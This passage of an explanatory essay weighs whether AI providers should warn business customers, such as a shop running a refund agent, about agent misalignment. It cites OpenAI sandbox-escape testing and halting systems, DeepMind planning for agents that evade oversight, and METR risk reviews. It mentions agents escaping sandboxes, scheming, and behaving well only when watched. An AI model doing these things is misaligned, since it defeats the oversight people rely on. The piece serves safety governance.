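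EconoTimes reports that, at the research stage, OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes. If a research model gets online, its work stops automatically and the security team is alerted. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt, and output from its most capable research models also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. Before giving employees a model for general use, OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions by that model.

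OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. A record of 300 correct refunds might be part of the evidence, but the shop would also need evidence that the agent behaved the same way when nobody was checking.

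According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, DeepMind's June 2026 plan likewise assumes, for planning purposes, that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight, although most incidents its monitoring had flagged were misunderstandings or overeagerness. Google's guidance for customers, by contrast, mostly treats misalignment as a kind of mistake.

### Whether customers need the same warning

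The companies have good reason to take more precautions with their own agents, which may be more capable and less finished than the ones customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not put safeguards in place for internal use. Anthropic considers its own use of its models more likely to lead to a catastrophe than its customers' use.

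But OpenAI's three stages end with release to customers, so the model its employees are testing now may be running the shop's refund agent next year. Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is less likely to start with a customer than inside the company, but it is also less confident that its safeguards would prevent one that did. It rates prevention as "somewhat likely" for customers' use and "likely" for the internal threats it assesses. These ratings are about catastrophes, and a $420,000 loss at the shop would not count as one.

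A provider could also reply that the risk is currently low. METR's October review supports this, at least for catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models as of July. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to non-public data, METR also judged that risk to be low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

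This reassurance may not last, since METR based its October judgment mainly on the limits of what the models could do. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly models could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. A customer who gives an agent more autonomy because today's models are limited would have to reconsider that decision with each new model, and is unlikely to do so if nobody has explained that it depended on those limits.

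The most practical objection is that customers couldn't act on a warning about misalignment. The shop can't retrain a model or look for hidden goals in it, and if it treated every wrong refund as a sign of scheming, it would have less time for the ordinary mistakes that probably cause most of its losses. A long chapter on scheming AI in a guide to setting up a refund agent could do more harm than good.

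A short warning could still change some decisions. The shop might keep checking a random sample of refunds when it would otherwise have stopped because of the agent's good record. It might have someone review the agent's code and advice more carefully, choose a way of connecting to OpenAI's models that OpenAI monitors for misalignment, and report strange behaviour to the provider even when the loss was small. The shop could do all of this without being able to tell what the agent intended.

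OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require the organisations that deploy AI, and the people who use it, to secure the systems they control. It justifies this partly by the Hugging Face attack. If a shop has to secure its refund agent for that reason, it would help the shop to know that an agent that behaves well under review might stop doing so when no one is reviewing it.
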